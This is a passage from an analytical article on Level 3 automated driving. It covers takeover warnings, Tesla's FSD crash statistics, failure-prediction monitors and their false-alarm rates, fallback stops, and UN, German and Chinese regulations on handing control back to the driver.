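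Bainbridge advised leaving the human out of the hardest cases. A machine should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system. For a Level 3 car, this advice favours spending money on the fallback stop and on preventing unwarned failures before training drivers.

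### Is a supervised car safer than an unaided driver?

Carmakers reply that drivers may well become less attentive, but the car and driver together still crash less than a driver alone. Tesla offers the most data for this argument. Electrek reports that Tesla's safety page gives one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on. The other rates below come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

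| Who is driving | Miles per major collision | Advantage of FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Average American driver, by Tesla's estimate | 660,000 | 8.0 times |
| Driver of an older Tesla without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| Driver of a Tesla with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |
| Driver supervising FSD | 5.3 million | |

Active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, also work when a person drives, so most of the eightfold advantage over the average driver remains with FSD switched off. Koopman (2025) made the same point in *New Tesla FSD safety data* about earlier figures, in which a roughly sixfold advantage on highways shrank to 1.8-fold when the comparison was with Teslas that had these features.

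The figure for the average driver also uses a different definition of a serious crash. Tesla says it divided national mileage by the number of vehicles in crashes in which at least one car needed towing. For its own cars, it counts a major collision only if an airbag or similar device goes off. Koopman notes that a car can need towing without that happening, so the comparison probably makes human drivers look worse.

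Comparing FSD with Teslas that have active safety features is fairer, but the 2.4-fold advantage doesn't show that FSD prevented collisions. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the road. If drivers switch FSD off when glare or roadworks make them nervous, more of the hard miles are counted as manual driving, which would inflate FSD's advantage.

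Tesla counts a collision against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds before impact, whereas federal reporting rules use 30. In simulators, steering can take up to 40 seconds to settle after a takeover, so the shorter window could miss the crashes that Bainbridge's argument predicts. Koopman adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, and that Tesla publishes no separate figure for deaths. He concludes that the data can't show whether FSD is safer or more dangerous than driving the same car without it.

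Tesla's European road tests provide little evidence about serious crashes. Trained drivers covered 793,000 miles without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. At the American rate, manually driven Teslas with active safety features would have about 0.4 major collisions over that distance, so a record with none is likely even if FSD is no safer than manual driving.

Insurers' data avoid some of these problems because they don't come from carmakers. IIHS (2024), the American insurance industry's road safety institute, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. According to Edmunds, BMW and Mini cars with adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and those that also had lane centring had almost the same reduction. The studies cover older models, and their records don't show whether the system was on at the time of a crash. Still,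 they suggest that early lane centring neither reduced nor increased harm much.

Even if supervised cars turn out to be safer, a maker can't use their record to justify letting the driver look away. Suppose drivers supervising FSD miss 28% of its dangerous failures, as on the test track, and every remaining collision comes from a failure they missed. Without their help, the system would have a major collision about every 1.5 million miles instead of every 5.3 million. That would be worse than the record of people driving Teslas themselves with active safety features.

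## Whether a car can know in time that it will fail

A Level 3 car can predict some of its limits minutes ahead and others not at all. The table sorts them by how much warning is possible. The times are rough estimates.

| Kind of limit | Examples | Possible warning | What has to respond first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Motorway exit, end of the mapped stretch | Minutes | The driver |
| Gradual | Rain, fading lane markings, a clearing jam | Tens of seconds to minutes | The driver, while the car slows if necessary |
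| Sudden but visible | Stopped vehicle, debris, a car cutting in | A few seconds at most | The car |
| Hardware fault | Dead camera, failing brake component | None without a backup | The backup, then the driver |
| Unnoticed error | Undetected object, misread lane | None | A separate monitor, if there is one |

A planned exit 5 kilometres ahead is more than two minutes away at 130 km/h and five minutes away at 60 km/h. If lane markings fade over a kilometre, a car at 130 km/h has about 28 seconds. Werling and colleagues' example traffic-jam system also hands control back to the driver when the jam clears. This is the mildest case because the car can stay at 60 km/h until the driver is ready, though it will hold up the traffic behind.

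### The distance behind ten seconds

For anything the map doesn't show, the warning time depends on how far ahead the sensors can see. If the car keeps its speed while it waits for the driver and then has to stop, it needs:

distance = speed × waiting time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The table uses Drive Pilot's ten-second wait and assumes a dry road. In a gentle stop, the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and in an emergency stop it brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a half-second delay.

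| Speed | Distance covered in ten seconds | Ten seconds plus a gentle stop | Emergency stop with no wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 201 m | 26 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 374 m | 62 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 524 m | 100 m |

Makers of long-range lidar and radar for cars typically advertise ranges of 200 to 300 metres. The sensors detect a small, dark object such as a lost tyre much later than a lorry. The car also has to work out whether the object is in its own lane, and at 250 metres a lane is less than one degree wide.

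With a reliable view of 200 metres, a car can wait ten seconds and then stop gently from about 60 km/h. With 300 metres, it can do so from 84 km/h. The first speed matches the 60 km/h limit on the early BMW and Mercedes-Benz systems. That match depends on the assumptions, but the calculation shows why those systems started in traffic jams. At 130 km/h, a car reaches an obstacle 300 metres away in 8.3 seconds.

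A faster car can make up much of the difference by slowing as soon as it issues the request. If it brakes lightly, at 2 metres per second squared, from 130 to 60 km/h, it covers about 261 metres in the ten seconds and needs another 35 to stop, which just fits within 300 metres. But the car is then doing 60 km/h on a fast motorway, which is dangerous if the traffic behind doesn't expect it.

### Obstacles that leave the driver no time

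Sensor range doesn't help when the vehicle ahead hides a stopped one, as in BMW's case of the partly blocked lane. Suppose the car is following two seconds behind and the stopped vehicle comes into view about two seconds ahead. Drivers in the experiments took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond to a takeover request, so the car would hit the stopped vehicle before the average driver touched the controls.

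The car itself can still stop in time at low speed. A two-second gap at 60 km/h is 33 metres, and an emergency stop takes 26. At 130 km/h the gap is 72 metres and the stop takes 100, so the car would crash unless it swerved or had kept a longer gap. It would also start braking with 4.7 times as much kinetic energy as at 60 km/h. Hidden obstacles are therefore another reason to begin with slow traffic, since longer-range sensors don't help with them.

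Even with a clear view, the car has to deal with many obstacles alone. At 60 km/h, it can stop for anything it detects more than 26 metres away, but it can give the driver ten seconds' warning only beyond 167 metres. At 130 km/h, the distances are 100 and 361 metres. When it detects an obstacle between those two distances, the car has to brake first and alert the driver afterwards, as the BMW i7 did with the cardboard box.

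Werling and colleagues give this job to an emergency system that runs alongside the ordinary driving software. Camera, radar and lidar each have their own channel, which tracks objects and checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance from them. The car brakes if at least two of the three channels request emergency braking. This backup takes effect only when the ordinary software hasn't reacted enough, so its designers could ignore comfort and keep it simple.

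### Faults and spare parts

If a car depends on one camera and the camera fails, the car immediately loses its ability to drive itself, and any takeover request comes too late. If the car has a second system that can drive on its own, the same fault leaves it without a backup but still able to drive. It can then issue a takeover request and keep driving while it waits for the driver and, if necessary, through the fallback stop.

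Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a strict version of this design. The company built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, then combined the two systems. Shashua argues that such a car can carry on safely if one system fails, while a car that merges all its sensor data into a single picture has to stop driving at once. BMW's design falls between these two. Its ordinary driving software merges data from all the sensors, but the separate channels check its work and can switch the car to a safe fallback path.

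A spare helps only if the car detects the fault. A black camera image is easy to recognise, but a camera knocked one degree out of line still produces a plausible picture. At 200 metres, that error shifts an object sideways by about 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a lane. Comparing the camera's data with the lidar's could reveal the misalignment.

### How software predicts its own mistakes

Misjudgements are harder to detect than broken parts, because every component is working. A car can estimate its uncertainty, for example by running several separately trained neural networks on the same scene. If their answers vary widely, the car treats the scene as doubtful, but this check misses any mistake that all the networks make.

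Another approach uses a monitor to compare the driving network's internal description of a scene with those from its training data and flag unfamiliar ones. But unfamiliar scenes aren't necessarily dangerous, as Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, citing an earlier survey. A lorry painted in an odd pattern may be easy to avoid, while an ordinary one may be impossible to see in low sun.

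Engineers can also compare the outputs of two different systems, or train a monitor on past failures. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool took the second approach in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018). They recorded where a camera-based driving model departed from what human drivers had done, and trained another model to predict those departures so that the car could alert its driver early.

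The best-known result comes from BMW's test cars. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) trained a monitor on recordings of disengagements, the moments when the automation hands over or a safety driver intervenes. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) extended the work with 2,549 disengagements from six months of driving around Munich. The car's own safety checks triggered some of these. In others, the safety driver stepped in when the car would have carried on, so these recordings contain failures that the car had missed.

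Kuhn collected the ten seconds before each disengagement and an equal number of ten-second stretches of uneventful driving. He trained separate networks to tell the two apart from the car's motion, its camera images and its planned path, and the final monitor averaged their results. The scores below give the chance that a method rates a random stretch before a disengagement as riskier than a random uneventful one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

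| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Comparing the car's steering with a second network's | 0.58 |
| Uncertainty, from disagreement among five networks | 0.64 |
| Trained on disengagements, using the car's motion | 0.85 |
| Trained on disengagements, using the planned path | 0.87 |
| Trained on disengagements, using camera images | 0.92 |
| All three trained networks combined | 0.96 |

Seven seconds before a disengagement, the combined monitor detected more than 86% of failures and raised false alarms on fewer than 15% of uneventful stretches. The uncertainty method was no better than chance that far ahead.

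These figures probably overstate how well the monitor works. The cars drove noticeably faster in the uneventful recordings than before disengagements, so the networks may partly have learned to recognise slow, complicated city traffic, which would be less useful for predicting failures on a motorway. Kuhn also expects some failures to remain unpredictable, such as when a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. The method recognises only kinds of situation that the test cars have already met, according to *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, a press release from TUM, the university where Kuhn worked.

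The warning time was much shorter for errors in how the car perceives the road. Kuhn could predict which parts of a camera image the software would mislabel, but only up to half a second ahead. A car at 130 km/h travels 18 metres in that time. Half a second is enough warning for the car to start braking sooner, but too little to help a driver.

### Newer monitors

More recent work has improved the methods without lengthening the warning. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested monitors on two driving programs, one that maps the lanes around the car and one that plans its path. For the lane program, monitors that looked for unfamiliar inputs scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the same scale as Kuhn's. A monitor trained on the program's errors and reading its internal data scored 0.78, and one that read only the finished lane map scored 0.83.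 For the path planner, a monitor reading the internal data scored 0.87, and one reading the car's motion, route command and planned path scored 0.92.

A carmaker could therefore monitor a supplier's software without access to its internals. But these monitors assess the present output, not what will happen several seconds later, and they miss many errors. When Advani and colleagues discarded the 40% of frames that the best lane monitor rated riskiest, 23% of the remaining frames still had an average lane error of more than half a metre.

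Xiong and colleagues trained a monitor to predict whether a car's planned path would lead to a collision in the next few seconds. When they set it to catch half the collisions in recordings from real roads, between 46.5% and 63.1% of its alarms were correct, depending on the planner. In simulated emergencies, letting the monitor brake the car to a stop cut one planner's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. A few seconds' warning is too short for someone watching a film to take over, but the car can act on it immediately.

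The results are far worse in everyday driving. For *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected recordings from 173 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems and tested how well software could predict when a driver would take over. The best model recognised 28% of takeovers when allowed one false alarm per hour of driving. Its median warning was 3 seconds, the longest the test allowed. It did this mostly by detecting the driver's first movements on the pedals and wheel. When the researchers removed those signals and required a prediction at least a second before the driver acted, the best model recognised 2%.

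That test is harder than the one a Level 3 car faces. Drivers started 92.5% of the takeovers themselves, and a driver may take over for reasons unrelated to the software, such as wanting to turn off the road. But a purpose-built predictor also did poorly. Openpilot, the driver-assistance software in many of these cars, estimates its own chance of disengaging. On the few test drives where the researchers could recover its estimates, it scored 0.29 on a scale where guessing scores 0.12 and a perfect predictor scores 1. A fairly simple model with access to the driver's inputs scored 0.77.

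Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, excluded takeovers during turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, which left 6,206 in ordinary lane keeping and car following. They found that a takeover was more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking would have allowed. A Level 3 car could make the same comparison as it drives, though this covers only one kind of failure.

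Their data also show why a warning at the moment of disengagement is too late. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the two vehicles came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than they had in the previous five.

### One failure in 3.6 million checks

A monitor that looks accurate in a test can be useless on the road, because real failures are so rare. Suppose a car has one real failure per 1,000 hours and its monitor checks for trouble every second. It makes 3.6 million checks for each failure. The share of its takeover requests that are genuine is:

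*d* × *r* ÷ (*d* × *r* + *f* × *n*)

Here *d* is the share of failures the monitor catches, *r* is the number of failures per hour, *f* is the chance of a false alarm at each check, and *n* is the number of checks per hour. The figures in the table hold if the monitor catches 90% of failures and each false alarm leads to a separate request.

| Chance of a false alarm at each check | Needless requests | Share of requests that are genuine |
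|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36 an hour | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | One every 2.8 hours | 1 in 400 |
| 1 in 1 million | One every 280 hours | 1 in 5 |
| 1 in 10 million | One every 2,800 hours | 5 in 7 |

A monitor that is right 99% of the time when nothing is wrong would interrupt the film every 100 seconds. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, someone using the system for an hour a day would get a needless request about every nine months and a genuine one about every three years. In the worked case, four needless requests per real situation were acceptable in return for raising coverage from 99% to 99.9%, so one in a million is roughly the rate to aim for.

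Published monitors fall far short of what is needed. Kuhn's test set contained as many failures as uneventful stretches, so about 85% of the alarms seven seconds ahead would be genuine. If the car failed once per 1,000 hours, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that only about 1 alarm in 630,000 was genuine. False alarms come in runs, so the driver would not get a separate request each second. But if the monitor gave a false alarm 15% of the time and each run lasted 30 seconds, there would still be 18 runs an hour. The best model in *BATON* had one false alarm an hour. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that is 1,000 false alarms per real failure, about 250 times too many.

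Xiong and colleagues' results show the same effect on a smaller scale. In the simulator, about half the samples were collisions, and when their monitor was set to catch half of those collisions, 95% of its alarms were correct. On recordings of ordinary driving, where collisions were much rarer, at most 63.1% of its alarms were correct. The scenes also differed in other ways, so the rarity of collisions may not explain the whole drop.

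A car can predict its failures more reliably by using existing information about the road. If failures are 100 times as common near roadworks as on an empty stretch, an alarm near roadworks is far more likely to be genuine, so the monitor can use a lower threshold there.

### Coverage, earliness and false alarms

Lowering a monitor's threshold lets it catch more failures, and catch them sooner, but also causes more false alarms. How much a maker gains depends on the monitor. In *BATON*, a simple model caught 27% of takeovers at half a false alarm an hour and only 30% at two an hour. Catching takeovers early was harder. At one false alarm an hour, the same model caught 28% of takeovers in all, but only 12% at least three seconds ahead.

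A monitor that predicts failures may add little to warning coverage. If a car already gives timely warning of 90% of the situations it cannot handle, a monitor that catches 28% of the rest raises coverage to 92.8%. To reach 99%, the monitor would have to catch 90% of the rest, and those situations are also likely to be the hardest to predict.

Some published warning times are misleading because of how researchers score them. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025) criticises tests that treat any alarm before a crash as an early warning, even if the car was in no danger when the alarm sounded. Under that rule, a monitor that raises alarms at random can appear to predict crashes well in advance. The paper counts such alarms as false and compares monitors at fixed false-alarm rates, which is the comparison a carmaker needs.

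Redundant sensors involve a similar trade-off. Suppose each of three independent channels misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles and falsely reports one in 1 of every 1,000 checks.

| Channels that must agree before the car brakes | Obstacles missed | False alarms per check |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| Any two | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| All three | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

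Werling and colleagues chose two out of three so that a single faulty channel could neither prevent braking nor cause it. Real channels share some causes of failure, so both figures in the middle row would be higher in practice.

A less disruptive response also makes false alarms easier to accept. When a monitor detects only weak signs of trouble, the car can slow down or leave a larger gap without interrupting the driver. Slowing from 130 to 100 km/h reduces the distance it covers in ten seconds by 83 metres, and a needless slowdown adds little time to the trip. Hard braking is riskier because the car behind may run into it, and BMW's framework treats unnecessary braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement. It seems best to reserve takeover requests for limits that the car can predict reliably, such as exits, weather and detected faults, and to have the car drive more cautiously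 when an alarm is less certain.

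## What the rules require of the warning and of the stop that follows

Countries that apply UN vehicle rules approve Level 3 motorway systems under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The regulation covers roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. It normally requires a car to wait ten seconds after a takeover request before beginning a fallback stop.

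That is the minimum time the car must wait for the driver to respond, and it doesn't guarantee the driver that much warning before a hazard. If a car detects a closed lane only five seconds before reaching it, the regulation requires the car to issue the request immediately and to stop for the closure on its own if the driver does nothing.

### What triggers a request

The manufacturer has to declare in advance the types of situation in which its car will hand control back to the driver. The regulation sets the timing for each type.

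| Trigger | When the car must issue the request |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough to finish a fallback stop before reaching it |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry | On detection |
| Failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation | On detection |
| Driver leaves the seat | After one second |
| Driver unbuckles the seat belt | At once |
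| Too few signs that the driver is available | After at most 15 seconds of a separate warning |
| Driver presses a pedal or uses the indicator | At once |

Only planned events have a guaranteed lead time. If a car waits ten seconds for the driver to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for a fallback stop, it has to issue the takeover request at least 12 seconds before the exit at 60 km/h and 14.5 seconds before it at 130 km/h.

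For unplanned events, the length of the warning depends on the range of the sensors. The original text, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), required a forward range of at least 46 metres. At 60 km/h, a car covers that distance in 2.8 seconds, about as long as the average driver in the experiments took to touch the controls. With the minimum sensors, the driver could not be relied on to avoid a stopped lorry. The car could still stop in time by itself, since braking at 4 metres per second squared from that speed takes 35 metres. The regulation also requires the car to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates.

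### The ten seconds

The request must begin with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, which rules out the visual-only alerts that worked worst in experiments. Within four seconds, the car must make the warning stronger and add a vibration. If takeover times follow the illustrative curve used earlier, with a mean of three seconds, about one driver in five would not have responded by the four-second mark.

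Meanwhile, the car keeps driving. It may slow down but normally may not stop. After ten seconds it may begin the fallback stop. The regulation sets no deadline for starting it, so a maker can give the driver longer.

The regulation gives no reason for the ten-second figure. It is close to the average of 8.7 seconds that researchers recommend, but the text doesn't link it to any experiment. The figure also applies at every speed, although a car travels more than twice as far in ten seconds at 130 km/h as at 60 km/h. A figure based on sensor range would presumably vary with speed, so this one looks like a round number chosen to give the driver enough time.

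The car may begin the fallback stop immediately, without waiting ten seconds, after a severe failure such as a loss of power, failing brakes, a burst tyre or a dead control unit. The failure of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else makes it dangerous, so a car with one failed camera normally has to keep driving for the full ten seconds. It can do so only if its remaining sensors are sufficient.

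The other exception is an imminent collision, which the regulation defines as one that the car can't avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. The car must then brake as hard as necessary, or swerve if that is at least as safe, whether or not it has issued a request.

### What counts as taking over

During a request to take over, the system switches off if the driver holds the wheel and steers, brakes or accelerates firmly enough. It may also switch off if she only takes hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that she is attentive. She counts as attentive if she looks mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors, or turns her head towards the driving task.

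This check covers a small part of what Wintersberger and colleagues call a full handover. A camera can show that the driver glanced at a mirror, but not that she noticed the lorry in it. Drivers in Gothenburg hit an obstacle even though they were looking at it.

After the handover, the car may not switch itself to a Level 2 mode that keeps steering, because the driver might think the car is still driving itself. It may gradually withdraw its steering support, and automatic emergency braking must stay on.

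### Checking that somebody is there

While the system drives, it must monitor whether the driver could take over. It must treat her as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have shown within the last 30 seconds that she is available. If she is treated as unavailable, the car issues a warning, and if she doesn't react within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

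If a driver faints just after passing the check, a car that waits the minimum ten seconds can therefore take up to 55 seconds to begin stopping. At 130 km/h, it travels about 2 kilometres in that time. The system is still working throughout, so the driver's absence matters only if she has to take over.

Suppose drivers fall asleep once every ten hours of use and the monitor always detects this within the limits. A driver would then be asleep at the wheel for at most 45 seconds in ten hours before the car issued a request, so she would be asleep for about 1 in 800 unplanned events. That adds little to the worked case's *q* of 0.01 for drivers who respond too late.

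But the monitor would also issue a takeover request every time she fell asleep, and each request that failed to wake her would end in a fallback stop. Strict driver monitoring makes unanswered emergencies rarer but fallback stops more common, so its value depends on how safe those stops are.

### From traffic jams to 130 km/h

The first version of the regulation limited speed to 60 km/h. *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes a system approved under that version as mainly a traffic-jam assistant. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects regulatory documents, Switzerland argued that raising the limit to 130 km/h would be counterproductive, partly because it was revising its traffic rules around the lower figure, and Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals. The UN forum still adopted the change in June 2022, according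 to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), and it took effect in January 2023.

The ten-second warning and the gentle braking also apply at the new speeds. The main safeguard added with the higher limit is that a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a fallback stop, so that it can try to reach the hard shoulder.

A car needs good rear sensors to change lanes when its driver is unresponsive. If it detects no vehicle behind it, it must assume that one is approaching from just beyond sensor range, at up to 30 km/h over the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The lane change must not force that vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 metres per second squared.

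The table applies this rule to a move into a slower lane on a motorway with a 130 km/h limit. It assumes that the other driver begins braking 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins and ends up half a second behind the car, the smallest gap the rule allows.

| Speed of the car when it changes lane | Distance its rear sensors have to cover |
|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 31 m |
| 80 km/h | 87 m |
| 60 km/h | 124 m |

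The slower the car is going when it changes lanes, the further behind it must be able to detect traffic. A car that brakes before finding a gap can get stuck in the fast lane. The regulation doesn't normally allow a lane change in the first three seconds of the stop, unless the car can make it as safely as an ordinary lane change or would otherwise miss its stopping place. Braking at 4 metres per second squared for those three seconds would slow a car from 130 to 87 km/h, so a sensible design would have the car brake lightly until it had changed lanes.

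### Stopping in a live lane

The aim is to reach the shoulder, but the regulation only requires the car to stop where the risk is the lowest achievable in the circumstances. That can be its own lane if traffic is dense or the road has no shoulder. A car approved only for speeds up to 60 km/h may always stop in its lane.

That is a reasonable plan in a traffic jam, where the vehicles behind are slow or already stationary. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop from 60 km/h in about 42 metres, but needs about 136 metres from 130 km/h. Drivers also expect stationary cars in a jam, but not on an open motorway.

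When a Level 3 car stops in a fast lane, the danger comes mostly from vehicles that arrive later. The stopped car is the same kind of obstacle as the stationary vehicles in the two Ford BlueCruise crashes, and some approaching drivers will be relying on Level 2 systems.

The risk of a collision therefore grows with the length of the stop. If a lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, 250 of them approach a car that is stopped for ten minutes. The worked case assumes that one stop in ten ends in a collision (*m* = 0.1). For a ten-minute stop, that would require only about 1 in 2,400 approaching drivers to fail to avoid the car. At the same failure rate, a 40-minute stop would end in a collision about one time in three. This illustration is probably too pessimistic for long stops, because a queue soon forms and later crashes happen at its tail.

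The regulation does little to shorten the wait. The hazard lamps come on when the stop begins and stay on afterwards, except while the car is indicating a lane change. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The car may not move again without manual input, and nobody can reactivate the system until the car has been restarted. These rules are sensible for a driver who was distracted and is now alert, but if she is unconscious, the car stays in its lane until somebody reaches it.

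*Automated vehicles*, the 2026 paper on leaving the stopped state, covers the tasks and responsibilities of a remote intervention operator, a person outside the vehicle who helps to resolve such stops. This role applies to driverless vehicles, for which EU rules also allow an on-board operator who can order certain low-speed manoeuvres, according to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary of legal terms. The owner of a Level 3 car has neither kind of operator, although Drive Pilot's emergency call tells rescuers where the car is.

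### How often stops happen, and how they end

The cars record much of the data needed for an estimate. Regulation 157 requires a data recorder that logs each takeover request, its cause, and each time the driver switches the system off. If makers pooled these logs, they could count how many requests drivers answered within ten seconds and how many led to a stop. The logs would not record whether something hit the stopped car ten minutes later.

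Driverless taxis offer little help, since the best-known case, Baidu's in Wuhan, was a mass stoppage and can't give a rate for individual cars.

Testing the stop directly would give a better measure. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes adding "transferability" to the car industry's standard for faults. This is the probability that the car itself completes a safe fallback before the fault becomes dangerous, and engineers would assess it alongside the driver's ability to prevent harm. Testers would record how long the car took to detect the fault, start the manoeuvre and come to rest. They would also record where it stopped and the share of attempts that succeeded, with a margin of error.

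The share of attempts that fail corresponds to *m*. According to the paper, a success rate is evidence only if it is reported with its conditions, including the part of the operating domain, the kind of fault, the traffic at the time and the type of stop. By the rule of thumb for trials without failures, about 30 stops without a failure would support an *m* below 0.1 for one set of conditions, such as a failed camera on a dry motorway at night. Supporting the same limit in rain would take another 30.

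Regulators have not settled how to count crashes that happen after a stop. In July 2026, a group drafting guidance on the newer UN rules removed provisions about the chosen stopping place, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. The group postponed dealing with cases where that place may have contributed to a collision before the car moved again. Until regulators decide, a maker could report a stop as successful even if a lorry then hit the car.

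### Germany and China

Section 1a of the German Road Traffic Act requires the system to alert the driver with a sufficient reserve of time before handing over, but German law has no ten-second figure of its own. Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic, but she must stay alert enough to take over without delay. She has to do so when the system prompts her, or when obvious circumstances, such as a burst tyre that the car fails to report, show that it is necessary.

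"Sufficient" is a more demanding standard than a fixed wait if a court takes it literally, because the time required depends on the situation. A car could follow the UN rule exactly and detect the roadworks six seconds ahead, and a judge could still have to decide whether six seconds were enough for that driver. But engineers can't design to this standard, because they learn how much time it requires only after a crash.

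China has chosen a mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026. 蔺 (2026) reports in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* that the industry ministry published it on 4 August 2026 and plans to apply it from 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and lorries, but not automated parking. A Level 3 system must monitor the driver's ability to take over. The standard also sets requirements for when and how the car performs a fallback stop, and requires the system to be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver.

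Testers will check a maker's safety documents and then run trials on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The maker must also tell buyers plainly what the system can't do and when their role changes. The Chinese delegate told a UN working party in January that China's national rule builds on the draft UN text and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

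### The newer UN regulation

That UN text covers much more than motorway lane keeping. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The two parallel documents are a technical regulation that countries such as the United States can write into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

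Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives those countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted and takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The UN's global technical regulation on automated driving systems sorts features into two groups, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. The first group, which corresponds roughly to Level 3, needs a "fallback user" who has to take over when asked, and the second does not. If the fallback user is missing or fails to respond, the car has to bring itself to a controlled state of reduced risk.

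*Automated Driving Roles* paraphrases the definition of a fallback user as someone who must be inside the vehicle, sit correctly and be able to take over, and who must be touching the steering control before the system finishes switching off. A remote operator therefore can't be the fallback user.

The new regulation relies less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that it depends more on the maker's safety management, documented safety argument and monitoring after sale than on pass or fail criteria. This suits a rule meant to cover everything from driving in traffic jams to city taxis. But it is less precise about the handover than Regulation 157, and several governments want that precision back.

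According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, submitted amendments for a meeting in October. The car would have to suspend films and similar activities when the handover begins, use at least two kinds of signal, and strengthen the warning if the driver didn't respond. Regulation 157 already requires all of this. Another amendment would replace the test of whether the user is touching the steering wheel with a tougher one. The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls, be looking at the relevant parts of the road and have responded appropriately.

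The most important amendment would require the car to stop by itself, instead of passing control to an unprepared person, if too little time remained for a safe handover. The proposals refer to the time available for the transition rather than a fixed number of seconds, so the car would have to estimate both how long it has and how long its driver needs. The evidence on takeover times suggests that it can estimate the time available much better than the time the driver needs.

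The working group taking over the regulation first meets in The Hague on 7 December and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts, so Regulation 185 will probably take effect without these changes.

### The dispute over Level 3

Defenders of Level 3 argue that a handover with plenty of warning, on a simple road, is both safe and useful. The driver can do other things during the dullest part of the journey, and the car doesn't have to handle every junction between her house and her office. Critics, including Mobileye, reply that a car whose driver may look away has to be able to come to a safe stop without her, and that once it can, its safety no longer depends on her response.

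The two sides disagree mainly about whether a safety calculation should rely on the driver taking over. Both want the car to hand over control, since otherwise it would have to stop on the hard shoulder at the end of every motorway trip.

The table applies the reliability formula to the dispute. It gives the chance that a warned situation goes unrescued, with *q* at 0.01 as before. In the last column, the car stops without making a request.

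| Chance that the fallback stop fails | Drivers take over badly 1 time in 1,000 | Drivers take over badly 1 time in 100 | Car stops without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 92 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the car's fallback stop often fails, asking the driver to take over helps a great deal, even if she is clumsy. If the stop fails only as often as drivers take over badly, asking her makes the car no safer. If the stop is more reliable than that, asking her makes the car more dangerous, because she takes control in 99 cases out of 100 and sometimes gets it wrong.

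These values are illustrative, but they suggest that both sides can be right about different cars. In a slow jam, either approach can work because stopping in lane is easy and the driver usually has little to do. At 130 km/h, a stop in lane and a startled driver are both dangerous, and the only real improvement is a car that reliably reaches a safe place. The critics have the stronger case at that speed, and the rules have moved some way towards their position by requiring lane changes above 60 km/h.

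SAE submitted a proposal for interpreting Regulation 185, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under it, features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe, legal place when they leave their operating domain. If regulators accept that reading, manufacturers will not be able to justify a worse stop on the grounds that a driver is on board.

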